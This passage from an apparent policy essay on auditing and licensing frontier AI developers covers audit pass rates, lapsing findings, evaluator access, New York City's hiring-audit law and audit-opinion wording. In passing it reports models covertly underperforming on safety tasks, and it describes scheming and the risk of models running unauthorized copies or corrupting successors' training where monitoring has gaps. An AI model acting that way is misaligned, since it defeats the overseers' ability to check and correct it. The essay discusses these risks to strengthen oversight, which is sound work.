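In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers made a related objection to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. One of their strongest counterarguments was that the tests covered a narrow set of tasks and were less independent than their number suggested. They also argued that tests of behavior alone cannot give enough assurance for a very high-stakes decision. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that models can also behave differently from one setting to another without disclosing it.

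### How much a pass should change belief

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious fault. Auditors catch 60 of them and pass the other 40. They also wrongly fail 5% of the 900 sound developers, so 855 sound ones pass. Of the 895 developers that pass, 40, or about 4.5%, have a serious fault. That is a little less than half the 10% rate among all 1,000 developers.

| Arrangement | Faulty developers that pass (of 100) | Sound developers that pass (of 900) | Share of passing developers that are faulty |
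|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor that catches 60% of faults | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| One auditor that catches 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Two auditors that each catch 60%, both of which must approve | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Developer consults five such auditors and uses the most favorable | 92 | 900 | 9.3% |

The last two rows assume the auditors make mistakes independently. If both auditors in the third row use the same tests, the second will miss the same faults as the first and add very little. In the fourth row, a pass is almost worthless, since 10% of developers were faulty to begin with. Audits under Gujarat's old system had the same weakness.

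The result depends heavily on how common faults are. If 30% of developers had a serious fault, about 15% of those that passed a single auditor that catches 60% of such faults would still have one. Sound developers can also fail. In the first row, they make up 45 of the 105 that fail, which is a good reason to let a developer challenge the finding before it loses a licence.

An official who sees only the average catch rate also can't tell whether auditors are missing the most dangerous faults. Suppose 50 of the 100 faulty developers skipped promised tests, and auditors catch 95% of those. The other 50 have models with a hidden ability to help with weapons, and auditors catch only 25% of those. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 37 or 38 of the 40 faulty developers that pass have models with the hidden weapons ability.

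All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for frontier AI. A state could estimate the catch rate by testing its auditors on models with planted faults (see the section on accreditation). Learning how many developers are faulty would be harder.

### Findings that go out of date

Larkfield passes its audit on March 1. On March 20 it gives the model a tool for running programs on other computers. Brightwater never tested the model with that tool, but customers can still read the favorable report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

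Under one proposal, each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and would lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would review each part of a company as often as it changes. They might review management once or twice a year, examine a new model at release, and use software to monitor its behavior continuously for changes.

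This works well for a clear change, such as a new tool, but less well for gradual changes, because experts have not agreed on how much a model must change before it needs another audit.

### Too little access, too little time

Several outside evaluators had trouble getting enough access in the autumn of 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but wrote that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

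In one of the first projects, Apollo Research had four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This disclosure was useful because reporting "no problems found" without mentioning the limits would have misled readers.

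Developers can give better access when they choose to. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the most generous arrangement so far. But a company can narrow a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI had not set any terms of access when it announced in September that outsiders would be able to assess its models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

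A licence is a better solution because it can make missing evidence count against the developer. Financial auditors who can't get necessary records may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. If a state accepted only a completed, favorable opinion, Larkfield could not sell its model until it let Brightwater finish the audit. The state would also have to protect Brightwater from pressure to sign early, which will be strong when each week of delay costs Larkfield $10 million.

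### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may never involve a product on sale. A model working inside a company might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

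Whether that happens depends on the company as well as the model. Larkfield's software may monitor 95% of the places where the model runs but miss the one the model exploits. An auditor who tests only the finished chatbot will not learn about the unmonitored 5%.

Apollo proposes embedding evaluators with the same access as employees. It could benefit from this, because it has been preparing to do the work itself, but the reasoning is sound. An evaluator who is there during training can at least ask why a test version has access to the internet. Even so, an embedded evaluator could miss a training run that the company deliberately hid. An audit report should therefore say whether a pass covers internal models, and most readers should assume that it does not if the report doesn't mention them.

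### No agreed meaning of "safe enough"

Two auditors can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a model should pass. Suppose both find that Larkfield's model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 3%. One might pass the model because the chance is still small, while the other might fail it because the chance has tripled.

Official documents do little to settle such disagreements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's proposed federal framework bases its duties to test models and protect whistleblowers on the term "severe risk" but never defines it.

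The best reply is that elected officials can set the standard even if scientists cannot, and that statistics can then show how much testing it requires. Kaur describes one method. Suppose officials judge that licensing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and at first think the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. They should license it only if the evidence makes the odds at least 100 to 1 that it is safe. If "dangerous" means that the model fails on 1% of requests and "safe" means half that rate, this takes 915 independent trials without a failure. If "dangerous" means one failure in 10,000 requests, and "safe" is again half that rate, it takes 92,097.

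The first number is practical, but the second probably is not for tests that need an expert to judge each answer. A state that chose the stricter standard would need other evidence, such as experiments with novices or an examination of the model's inner workings. The calculation does not determine whether a catastrophe is 100 or 10,000 times worse than a delay, so officials have to choose a number and defend it.

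### What happened in New York City

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The rule resembles a licence condition because using the tool without an audit is unlawful, but employers do not have to apply for permission.

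The auditor compares how often the tool advances people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so a tool that advanced women half as often as men would satisfy it, though the employer might be breaking other laws.

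In late 2023, about four months after the city began enforcing the law, researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, and most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Part of the explanation is that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under city rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview would not need an audit, even if another employer using identical software did. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of 26 that answered the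 researchers' questions, 23 said that it did not.

The gap means that nobody can assume all 373 missing audits are violations. Some of these employers may have used no such tool, and others may have hidden the audit deep in their websites or never heard of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

But the wording is only part of the explanation, because auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The fine for leaving it unpublished could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad result might cost much more. In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers withholding the worst results, but does not prove that they did.

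The city also enforced the law poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The definition can't explain the 17 potential problems, because these employers had already published audits and the city had not checked them carefully.

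The published audits were weak evidence. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), city rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and counting those applicants could often have lowered a ratio below 0.8.

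A frontier AI licence would avoid some of these problems, because Larkfield could hardly deny that it had trained a model above a fixed computing threshold. But the same gap would remain if the law let Larkfield decide which of its changes were "major" enough to need an audit. Developers should have to tell the state about every change, including those they consider minor. Auditors should send every report directly to the state, so that a developer cannot withhold an unfavourable one.

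### False comfort

New York's hiring law required companies only to measure certain ratios and publish them. Gerchick and colleagues recount that when the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". A reader who believed those reports might have trusted a tool with a terrible ratio because it had been audited.

A hospital could make the same mistake with Larkfield. Before the audit, it might have had its own staff test the model for a month. If it skips those tests because the state has licensed the model, patients could be worse off than if there had been no audit, especially if Brightwater examined weapons risks but not whether the model reads scans correctly.

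A pass might also make Larkfield less careful. If another $8 million of safeguards would reduce the damages Larkfield expects to pay by $10 million, it will add them, because it saves $2 million overall. But if courts halved the damages because of a pass, the same safeguards would reduce expected damages by only $5 million, and Larkfield would skip them. Nobody appears to have measured whether frontier developers relax after an audit. Some may become more careful, since a developer that expects Brightwater to return next year has a reason to fix the problems Brightwater criticized.

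The effect therefore depends partly on how much weight a court gives a pass. In most American negligence cases, meeting an official standard is evidence that a company took care, but not proof. The July version of California's SB 813 took a similar approach. A state could make this explicit and let a developer cite a pass only if the audit covered the risk in question, the pass was still valid, and the developer had withheld nothing important from the auditor. Under that rule, if Larkfield passed an audit of weapons risks and its model then helped a thief empty bank accounts, it could not cite the pass in its defense. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability without a blanket exemption is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences.

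New York's experience also shows that an honest audit can create evidence for a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to avoid audits. Exempting audited companies from all liability would remove that fear, but also the incentive to do better than the audit requires. It would be better to make the audit compulsory and send the report straight to the state, because Larkfield would then have no choice about whether the evidence exists.

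### What an audit opinion should state

Much of the false comfort people take from a passed audit comes from reports that give only a verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report include what the auditor did and did not examine, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. An audit opinion on Larkfield's chatbot could follow this format.

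| Part of the opinion | Wording that misleads | Wording a hospital could use |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Larkfield's AI systems" | The main chatbot, version 4, with filters on; no internal models, data centers or medical uses |
| Evidence | "Extensive testing" | 300 independent requests for help with biological weapons and no harmful answers, so a failure rate of about 1% on similar requests remains possible |
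| Assurance level | None given | Level 1; Brightwater did not check that customers get the version it tested |
| Conclusion | "Safe" | No reliable way found around the filters in three weeks |
| Reservations | None given | Larkfield refused to provide records of past incidents |
| Expiry | "Certified 2027" | September 1, 2027, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model, its tools or its filters |

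The wording in the right-hand column is less flattering, so Larkfield would surely prefer to advertise with the other. The state could require the right-hand wording wherever the company advertises its pass. It could also keep a public register showing whether each opinion is still valid, similar to the live tracker that Brundage and colleagues suggest. A hospital that looked up Larkfield on March 21 would then see that the opinion had lapsed the day before, when the company gave its model a new tool.
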